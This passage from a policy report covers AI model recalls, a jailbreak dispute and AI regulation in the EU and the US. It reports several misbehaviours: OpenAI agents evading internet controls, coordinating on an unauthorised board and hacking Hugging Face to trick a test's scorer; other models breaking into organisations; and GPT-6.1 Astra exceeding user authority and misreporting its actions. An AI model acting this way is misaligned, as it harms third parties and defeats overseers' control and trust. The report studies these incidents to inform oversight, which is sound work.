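The government saw the jailbreak as far more serious. According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, it held that the method could give Fable users "Mythos-level capabilities". But the letter did not detail the concern, and Anthropic says that officials at first gave it only verbal evidence. Anthropic's tests are the better public evidence because other people can check the models they name. Anthropic had the most to lose, though, and its tests cover only what Amazon's researchers obtained. An official who saw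 the safeguards fail within three days could reasonably wonder what a more determined attacker would obtain.

Anthropic's comparison also does not imply that the government should have done nothing. If several models could help an attacker equally well, a regulator might restrict all of them or none. The order applied to one company's models and did not cover OpenAI's. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, said that officials should expect OpenAI's and Google's models to have similar capabilities.

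The choice of company raised suspicions because Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon, which had labelled it a national security risk after a contract dispute. The administration said the order was unrelated, and one official told the *Financial Times* that fixing the jailbreak could resolve the matter, as it eventually did. But Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly connected the order to his own quarrel with the company.

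Outside critics disagreed about who was to blame. In Hendrix (2026), *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" because the same government was loosening controls on advanced chip sales to China. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, saw it as further politicising AI, but added that Anthropic had invited such controls. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed "ridiculous fear mongering" by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

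Two days before the order, Amodei had called for AI regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, under which the authorities would have unsafe models "blocked or reversed". After the order against it, Anthropic still said that the government should have the power to stop unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law by Congress and based on technical facts.

### The repair

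Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, nearly nineteen days after the shutdown. According to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to address the models' security risks and work with the government on standards for future models.

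A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic responds that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. Repeated attempts also give its monitoring more chances to detect the person making them.

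The repair dealt with one technique, and security experts had warned that others could follow. It also made Fable 5 more likely to refuse harmless requests during ordinary programming. A recalled dehumidifier normally has a fault that its owner never wanted. The ability to find flaws in software, however, is useful to defenders, so stricter blocking always takes something useful away from legitimate users. The Commerce Department had stopped the product, but Anthropic reports that researchers at the department's own AI testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

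### A scale for jailbreaks

The affair showed that developers and governments had no shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners are drafting a scale that would rate a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the user gets beyond existing tools | Weaker, widely available models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
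| Breadth: how many kinds of attack it helps with | One narrow task | Many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation: how much work an attack would still take | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two attempts |
| Discoverability: how easily someone can obtain the technique | It takes specialist knowledge | It is well known and available online |

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on capability gain and breadth. It would probably score higher on ease, because the request resembled an ordinary programming task. The overall rating would then depend heavily on how the scores are combined, and Anthropic's outline of the scale does not specify a formula. Suppose the four scores were 1, 1, 9 and 7 out of 10. Their average is 4.5, which looks moderately serious, but their product is 63 out of a possible 10,000, which is negligible. Multiplying makes more sense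 here, because a jailbreak that gives nobody any new capability does no harm, even if everyone knows about it.

If a jailbreak is scored by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, one that would have been alarming one year will score low the next as rival models improve, even though an attacker can do just as much damage with it. This measure is reasonable for deciding whether to suspend a single model, since suspending it would achieve little if attackers could use another. But a government cannot use it to judge whether the whole industry has become too dangerous. American reactors, by contrast, must meet an absolute limit on core damage, regardless of how safe other reactors are.

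The proposal also leaves open what score would justify a suspension. Anthropic promises to start countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, but a government would want to act well before such attacks began.

### A quick stop without a published standard

Few products can be stopped as fast as Fable 5, because users could not keep their own copies. Anthropic disabled both of its models on the evening the order arrived. By comparison, aviation authorities took three days to ground the 737 MAX worldwide after its second crash, and that was exceptionally quick.

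The order also came before any known harm. Anthropic said nobody had shown it a concerning jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to a harmful result. Acting this early is reasonable if the danger is real, since the FAA's mistake with the MAX was to wait for more evidence after it had found the fault. But regulators need a way to decide which warnings to act on. Nuclear regulators classify an event as a precursor only above a set probability of core damage. The Commerce Department published no comparable threshold, so developers could not tell what finding would get a model suspended.

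Congress had not created a procedure for such a case. A June 2 executive order had set up voluntary federal testing but no way to stop a release, and lawyers questioned whether export controls could regulate access to a model at all. OpenAI was soon affected too. It limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to partners the administration had approved, and said this should not become normal practice. In November, a panel convened by California's governor recommended an emergency shutdown power for the state, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

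Export controls were also an odd way to address a safety problem. They shut out allied governments, some of which were relying on Mythos to find flaws in critical computer systems, but did not legally bar an American criminal from using Fable. The order became a general recall because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. Toner called the method "very poorly suited" to its purpose.

Withdrawal will become more disruptive as more people depend on these models. OpenAI could give users the previous version of GPT-4o when it withdrew the flattering update, and Fable's customers could still use Anthropic's older models. But a hospital or an army that had built its work around one model might not be able to switch in an evening. A week before the order, a US presidential memorandum told national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system their missions relied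 on without the government's knowledge and approval. Such a rule protects soldiers from a sudden shutdown, but it could also make the systems with the most dangerous uses among the slowest to withdraw.

### Copies, thefts and finished attacks

A developer could not withdraw an open-weight model this quickly. Even if 99% of the people who downloaded it deleted their copies, the rest could keep using it and make unlimited new copies. The repair that brought Fable 5 back would also be impossible. Anthropic runs its new classifier on computers it controls, but someone running a downloaded model can leave such a filter out.

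Open-weight models usually lag behind the best hosted ones in capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months in May 2026. At that pace, an ability that first appeared in a hosted model in June would be available for download by about October. A government that suspended the hosted model would give defenders some time to repair their software, but the suspension could not keep the ability out of circulation.

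DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for open weights, has now accepted part of this argument. On December 3, 2026, it published a policy under which it may keep its most capable future models from public download. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that the company will assess four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. The assessment gets stricter as a model approaches the most advanced technology in one of these areas. DeepSeek can withhold the weights if it cannot show a margin of safety against severe risks.

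DeepSeek's policy treats hosting a model and publishing its weights as separate decisions, so a model may pass for one and fail for the other. Before publishing a model, DeepSeek plans to test it without the online service's protections, which is sensible because people who download the model won't have those protections either. But DeepSeek wrote the policy, will carry out the assessments and can change the rules. It has not said that any particular model will stay closed, and the policy cannot recover weights DeepSeek has already released.

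A developer that keeps its weights private can still have them stolen, and switching off its own service would not affect the stolen copy. Anthropic is building new computer systems to protect its weights better, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Because a thief could take the weights before launch, the risk of theft is a stronger argument for guarding a model from the moment it exists than for testing it before release.

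Switching off a model also cannot take back the answers it has already given, just as a drug recall cannot take back pills that patients have swallowed. An attacker who has used the model to find a flaw in a bank's software still knows about the flaw and still has any stolen records. Only the bank can fix the software. Users also keep any dangerous instructions they have already saved.

### The Hugging Face incident

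The most serious publicly known AI accident of 2026 happened during testing, not in a released product. In July, OpenAI was testing how good several of its models were at hacking. The models ran as agents, so they could take actions on a computer as well as answer questions, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test. They got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the accident mainly to a model built only for internal research.

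OpenAI then let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices examining what had happened. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200. They were trying to cheat on the test by tricking the program that scored it.

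Hugging Face noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced, on July 21, that its models were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of its models' role only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and found that they had already been cancelled. Hugging Face had therefore begun to correct the problem before OpenAI knew that its own agents had caused it.

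Warnings came before the attack, as they did before the worst nuclear accidents. The behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research systems more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments.

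METR's investigators could say little about those missed warnings. OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports. The investigation is good evidence about what the agents did that week, but the account of how OpenAI let the problem develop comes from OpenAI.

Other developers had similar accidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins during tests by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs before concluding that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after a newspaper asked about it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model also gained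 access to Australian government websites in June, and that the company told Australia in September by writing to a public mailbox.

A recall could not have prevented any of these AI accidents, since there was no product to recall. Approval before release would also have come too late, unless the authority supervised development. Mirror bacteria pose the same difficulty, though their escape might be much worse. The AI accidents happened in systems that people could still shut down, and the companies learned from them.

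Detection has since become faster, but the response can still lag. On September 20 a model that OpenAI was training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In July the agents had needed less than four hours to find a general way to cheat on their test. OpenAI responded to the September incident by suspending training of its most powerful models until it was confident that it had better safeguards.

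### The model that OpenAI did not release

A few days later, on September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October and use it in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. The model was supposed to handle longer and more complex tasks with less human help.

In internal tests, Astra sometimes went beyond what a user had authorised without asking, and did not always report its actions accurately. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, notes that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, who runs OpenAI's safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". She described a trade-off in which a model that stops to ask permission at every obstacle is safer but gets less done. Astra had become less prone to what she called laziness.

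OpenAI launched the flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts, but it was able to restore the previous version in about a day. An agent that exceeds its authority is harder to put right, because restoring the previous model does not recover files the agent may have deleted or undo messages it may have sent. If the agent also reports its actions falsely, people take longer to notice the problem. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour of this sort, and it later blocked the launch of Astra for that reason.

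Cancelling a launch is also easier than withdrawing a product, because no customers depend on it yet. OpenAI disclosed little about what standard it applied or how far Astra fell short. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He acknowledged that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision but said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

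The cancellation also did not address the danger from testing inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that most of the known accidents came from internal testing and that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing Astra. Withholding a model from the public stops customers from misusing it, but the model could still escape from the laboratory.

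Google and Anthropic have also held models back. On September 30 Google withheld its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic announced on November 30 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. It also delayed training its next one from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop others. The training delay and the waiting period go further than OpenAI's decision on Astra because they apply before a model leaves the company.

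Amodei said that the delays were costly and that no particular security or safety risk had prompted them. He still opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to get ahead. The same worry about rivals limits a single company's restraint, since a competitor can release a similar model while the first company waits.

### Which catastrophes are still forecasts

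AI agents have now broken into companies and government websites without anyone telling them to. The much larger disasters people fear have not happened. No AI model is publicly known to have helped anyone start an epidemic or shut down a country's power grid, or to have escaped permanently from human control.

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model it shelved, as "critical" in this area, meaning that with the right tools it could find new flaws and attack well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. Britain's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. These findings and the real break-ins make serious damage plausible. But disabling a power grid for weeks is much harder than breaking into a company, because operators can disconnect and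 restore machines, and defenders have strong models too.

The public record on biological weapons consists mostly of precautions. Amodei wants mandatory tests for this danger, and Anthropic blocks certain biology questions in Fable 5. These steps show that developers are worried, but not how much a model would help someone who also needed materials, equipment and laboratory skill. If an attack succeeded, it could spread even after the model was shut down.

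The Hugging Face incident bears most directly on loss of control. Large numbers of agents cooperated for days against their developer's intentions, behavior that had previously been mainly a prediction. But they were working on a hacking test with reduced safeguards, and their actions seem to have been aimed at a better score rather than lasting independence. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. LeCun dismissed such fears in June, before the attack. The incident makes it harder to argue that agents will stay within their limits, but it provides little evidence about whether more capable ones could resist being switched off.

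Another forecast is that AI models will improve their own successors faster than people can check them. Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant to slow this process. If models did improve this fast, there could be less time between a warning and a disaster. This would make correction less effective, more so than prevention, because correction depends on that time.

Courts are starting to deal with past AI accidents. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over its agents' attacks, and Florida has asked a court to bar the company from developing new models without more safeguards. Such defendants can pay for harm on the present scale. Anthropic's market value of about $1.3 trillion is nearly seven times the Japanese government's 2016 estimate of the cost of the Fukushima disaster. But shares are not cash, and their price would probably collapse if the company's model caused a catastrophe.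 A small firm that published a dangerous open-weight model might have almost nothing to pay with, and it could not take the model back.

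## AI laws: what must be done before release and what can be ordered afterwards

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires developers to get a licence before releasing an AI model. Both mostly ask developers to test their own models and describe their own precautions. They differ more in what a government can do after release. The EU can order a recall and California can seek fines, while the US federal government relies mainly on voluntary promises, apart from the export controls it used against Claude Fable 5.

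### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add other models to this group.

The developer of such a model must test it, partly by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the risks. The developer must also protect the model against hackers and report serious incidents. These duties still apply if the model is published under an open licence, according to the Arabic news site Arab48.

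OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that details how developers can comply with the EU's AI law. A developer that follows the code normally sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks before release. It must also report any serious disruption the model causes to critical infrastructure within two days, a serious security breach such as stolen weights within five, a death within ten and most other serious harm within fifteen. By comparison, American law requires the seller of a dangerous appliance, such as a defective dehumidifier, to report it within 24 hours.

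The developer does not have to wait for the AI Office to respond before releasing the model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before release, but the Act does not require it to.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Under Article 91 it can demand information. If the answers are insufficient, or if its scientific advisers warn of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. Article 93 then lets it require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

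The EU AI Act distinguishes between withdrawing an AI system, which stops it from reaching more customers, and recalling it, which means taking it back from customers who already have it or disabling it. Both could work for a hosted model, but only withdrawal could work for an open-weight model, because the provider can't retrieve or disable copies that people have already downloaded.

The European Commission sent the first formal demands for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers it has not named about safety and security, and more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Arab48 says the replies from those 30 companies were about safety, which would make the safety inquiry seem broader than Mondaq's more detailed account suggests.

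On September 11, after the attacks by OpenAI's agents, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The threat is more credible for a flaw that develops slowly than for an emergency, because the Commission would first have to gather evidence, and its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

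The Act may also cover models that a company never releases, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns developers not to assume otherwise. The Act's preamble exempts a model that a company uses purely internally, but only if the use is not essential to a service for others and does not affect people's rights. A model that breaks into another company during a test might not qualify for this exemption, although the wording is open to dispute.

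### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and then follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law sets no maximum level of risk for a model.

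Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the definition requires that somebody has already been hurt. The theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

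The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so whether California's law covered it depends on the exception for tests "designed" to make AI agents evade their own developer. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, and lawyers could argue over whether that test fits the exception. Nuclear regulators avoid this difficulty because their definition of a precursor does not require an injury.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's original bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final amendments dropped this condition for release and brought the law close to California's. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

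Fines under the California and New York laws are small for large AI companies. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU could fine a company with $10 billion in annual revenue up to $300 million. Neither state law lets officials shut down a model, which is why the panel convened by California's governor in November recommended adding that power.

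Congress may soon change what states can do. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would cover developers above the same 10^26 threshold and bar states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. On November 19 one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her party will control both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Republican sponsor has not accepted the changes. It also reports that a business leaders' group wants the government to have authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models, which would go much further than another reporting duty.

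### The federal order and the White House accord

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before its wider release, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The National Security Agency runs classified tests of what the models can do. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any intention to create mandatory licensing.

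The order's main purpose is to get flaws in other companies' software fixed. If a model is good at finding flaws, early access gives the government and its "trusted partners" up to a month to repair some of them before attackers can use the model. This is useful even if nobody can block the release, but a month is short for a power company that must update thousands of machines. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government annoyed smaller developers by keeping the detailed framework private. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how well the system works.

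On September 29, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed a one-page accord with the White House. They promised to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour during training and after release. An internal team and then an outside auditor will check the monitoring, and a committee of each company's board will make sure that problems are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

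The companies have since agreed, at a meeting on December 3, to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Covering training is a strength of the accord, since the worst known accidents happened inside companies. But each signatory writes the standards its auditor will apply, and developers outside the accord have promised nothing.

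| Rule | Before release | Who checks | What triggers correction | What officials can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | The developer tests the model, reduces risks and secures it | The AI Office, if it chooses to | A breach of duties or a serious, substantiated concern about systemic risk | Risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines |
| California SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework and a report on the model | No official approves them | A missing or false report, or a failure to follow the framework | Fines, through a lawsuit by the attorney general |
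| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as California | A new state office, without power to approve models | Much the same as California | Fines, through a lawsuit by the attorney general |
| Federal order of June 2 | Nothing compulsory, though developers can offer early access | The NSA and other agencies | Discovery of flaws in other software | Nothing new |
| White House accord | Internal controls, by promise | Company staff, an outside auditor and a board committee | Problems that the checks reveal | Nothing, since the board committee enforces repairs |

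### Approval on the drug model

Proposals to license AI often point to the Food and Drug Administration. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the agency, examines the comparison in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (January 2024). Under approval regulation, as he defines it, the regulator requires a firm to run experiments on a new product and can then veto the product because of the results. A rule that only requires a firm to file a form or pay a fee before selling a product does not qualify.

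The EU requires the experiments, but its veto comes only after release. The June order offers government experiments without a veto.

A regulator's power to veto products also affects how firms behave before the regulator uses it. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable firm wants the regulator to trust it when it next applies for approval. Firms also run more experiments, because the regulator usually demands more evidence than they would. An AI company that plans a new model every few months would have a similar reason to cooperate.

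Carpenter finds the drug model a poor fit for AI for several reasons. A drug is a particular molecule, but users can cheaply adapt an AI model, and it is unclear which adaptations count as new products. If a regulator reviews every adaptation, its staff will have so little time for each that they may miss a dangerous one. If it reviews only the original models, a dangerous adaptation may escape review. The company that adapts or deploys a model may also be unknown to the regulator.

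Regulators also know roughly what to look for in a drug. Many strain the liver, for example, and researchers can estimate that risk from decades of measurements. An AI regulator would have to consider harms that have never happened and that perhaps no one has thought of. Carpenter suggests a "speculative pathology", in which experts work out possible disasters even when they cannot estimate how likely those disasters are. Reactor designers did something like this in the 1950s, when they had to plan for severe accidents before anyone could calculate the probabilities.

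One could reply that AI tests resemble the stress tests that regulators run on banks to find conditions that would make a single bank fail. Such a test does not need thousands of similar patients. Carpenter answers that he knows of no financial regulator that requires a stress test before a product's release, so somebody would still have to decide what result should block a model. Bank supervision also takes many people. He cites a count of more than 60,000 bank examiners in the United States, compared with the 36 staff in the EU's unit.

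He still wants to keep approval as an option. He argues that governments could try parts of it without building a whole agency, learn from the results and reverse what fails. Tests would also produce knowledge that other developers and the public could use. Colorado offers some evidence that AI rules are easy to reverse, since it replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before the main duties took effect. But the case for experimenting also requires that the effects of weak rules be reversible, and a government that strengthens its rules later cannot recover a model that someone has already published.

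Approval before release would help most where one failure could be very large or impossible to undo, because a refused model never reaches the public. It would not provide a way to stop people using copied weights, or settle who would pay if an approved model caused a disaster. It could also miss harm that appears slowly, as happened with Vioxx, or a weakness that testers overlook, as happened with Fable 5.

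A licence required only for release would also come too late to prevent accidents during development. The drug model can cover these if governments also copy the FDA's power to block tests on people. An AI regulator with the equivalent power could block an especially dangerous training run or hacking test.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Nobody could collect damages after a disaster that bankrupted the developer or destroyed the courts. When a smaller accident showed that a developer had risked such a disaster, the court would therefore add punitive damages to the ordinary compensation, even if nobody had acted maliciously or recklessly.

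Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million. Suppose there is also a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller accident with the same cause, which does $5 million of damage. If a court would charge the developer $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the expected payment is

1/100 × $10 billion = $100 million

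The developer then has a reason to consider the disaster before releasing the model, although it could never pay for the disaster itself.

This award would be 2,000 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. At nine times the compensation, the developer would pay $45 million, and its expected payment would be only $450,000. *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) is more favourable to Weil because the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did.

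The estimate of 1 in 10,000 is the harder problem. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, the right award would be $1 billion, but nobody can yet tell which of those probabilities is correct for an AI model. A jury would have to rely on rival experts and would lack the equipment records that nuclear regulators use to judge near misses.

Weil's proposal also depends on a smaller accident with the same cause happening before the disaster. Somebody has to discover that accident and sue, which is harder when a developer stays silent, as Google did for months about its model's break-ins.

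Punitive damages would partly solve the problem of a developer that cannot pay, because they would charge it while it still has money. They would also make better use of the failures that occur before a disaster. But a small company could not pay $10 billion either, and the proposal does not limit the size of a failure, stop anyone from using the model or undo any harm.

### When insurance makes firms careful

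Compulsory insurance could extend liability to firms with few assets, but insured firms may take less care, which economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. They can do so by inspecting firms, charging careful ones less, paying for safety research or refusing cover. They can also fail, by underpricing risk to win customers or by encouraging firms to complete checklists without reducing risk.

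Trout finds that insurers can help most with catastrophes that hurt people who aren't the company's customers. A company whose product injures its customers will lose sales, so it already has a reason to be careful. The market gives it much less reason to protect people who have never bought from it. Trout also argues that AI companies are racing for market share and that founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. Safety research is expensive, and rivals benefit from it without paying.

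Trout would prefer to require the main AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks only, and he opposes a broader mandate that also covers routine accidents. Ideally, the developers would use one specialised mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Like reactor owners under the Price-Anderson Act, its members would have a reason to watch one another. Trout would not let a developer satisfy the rule through a "pure captive", an insurer that it owns alone, because the risk would stay with the developer.

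Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit if more AI companies bought insurance, though he says the company did not fund the research. His framework is still useful because it explains insurance's failures as well as its successes.

Insurance mainly ensures that the injurer can pay, and only up to a limit. If a developer had to buy $10 billion of cover, the insurer would bear 1% of a $1 trillion disaster and would have no financial reason to prevent the other 99%. The insurer would help prevent large failures only if it had the skill to inspect developers and the power to refuse them cover. Compulsory insurance also conflicts with the proposal for punitive damages in some states, since California and New York generally do not let insurers pay such damages. Lawmakers there who wanted both would have to change those rules.

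### Regulating uses

A regulator could instead ignore the model and control how people use it. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, by Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), makes a strong case for this. The same model can screen job applicants, draft a contract and write a children's story. An employer needs to know whether it discriminates, a lawyer whether it invents cases, and a parent whether the story suits a child. A single rule for the model has to leave out the details that matter for each use.

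According to Wang and colleagues, regulators who target the model itself rely on what they can measure, such as its size or the computing power used to train it. These measures predict harm poorly. The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of California's, but ten times more computing does not make a model ten times more dangerous.

AI is also easier to test for a particular use. If software predicts whether borrowers will repay, an evaluator can compare its predictions with what borrowers did, and others can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no single task, so evaluators use sets of questions that may not resemble what people will ask it to do. Wang and colleagues would also regulate the other steps that lead to harm. For example, someone building a biological weapon with a model's help would still need materials, and a company that sells DNA can check its orders whichever model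 the customer used.

Much of the EU AI Act already regulates AI by how it is used, but this approach does not by itself guarantee strict or timely rules. The Act bans some uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. In July the EU postponed those duties until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Colorado's 2024 law also regulated uses. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that its replacement, based on giving people notice, removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

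The main weakness of this approach is that some harms arise before there is any use to regulate. No hospital or bank had deployed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and someone who steals a model's weights will not follow the rules for deployers. Regulators who each watch one use may also miss a fault that many uses share. If thousands of organisations rely on the same model, one bad update could affect all of them on the same day, much as one flood disabled most of the generators at Fukushima.

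Rules on how AI is used work well when failures are limited and noticeable, because a regulator who knows the setting can judge how much harm a mistake could do and order a single hospital, for example, to stop using a system. They also make it easier to identify who should pay for the harm. But they do little about a stolen or escaped model, and for those dangers governments need some control over the developer. Governments can combine the two approaches by making developers responsible for the few dangers that come from the model itself and using rules on use to cover the rest.

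### Harms that are hard to measure

Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, objects to treating AI mainly as a source of risk. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), she argues that risk regulation works best on harms that officials can count and poorly on harms such as a loss of dignity or privacy. She also argues that it can make political choices look technical, and that regulators who rely on it tend to assume people will use the technology once it is safer, so they rarely consider whether people should use it at all.

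Her other criticism is that a company can satisfy a regulator without compensating the people its system has already harmed. It can assess the risks of its hiring software and reduce the error rate, for example, while an applicant the software wrongly rejected gets nothing. A lawsuit could compensate that applicant, and the regulator would also learn from it about a failure that the company's assessment had missed.

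This criticism applies to nearly every rule in the table, because the rules cover what developers owe governments or promise each other. It matters less for rules against catastrophes, since compensation would mean little after a disaster that no company could pay for. But a government that regulates only catastrophic risk could leave people without a remedy for more common harms.

Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Victims can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban restricts a use of AI and also places a duty on developers. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a developer does not break the ban just because its general image generator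 can make such pictures, but does if they are a foreseeable result and the safeguards do not reliably prevent them.

The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, cover software. People injured by a defective AI system will be able to claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The rules cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or breaches of privacy, so a job applicant rejected because of an AI system's discrimination will have to rely on other laws.

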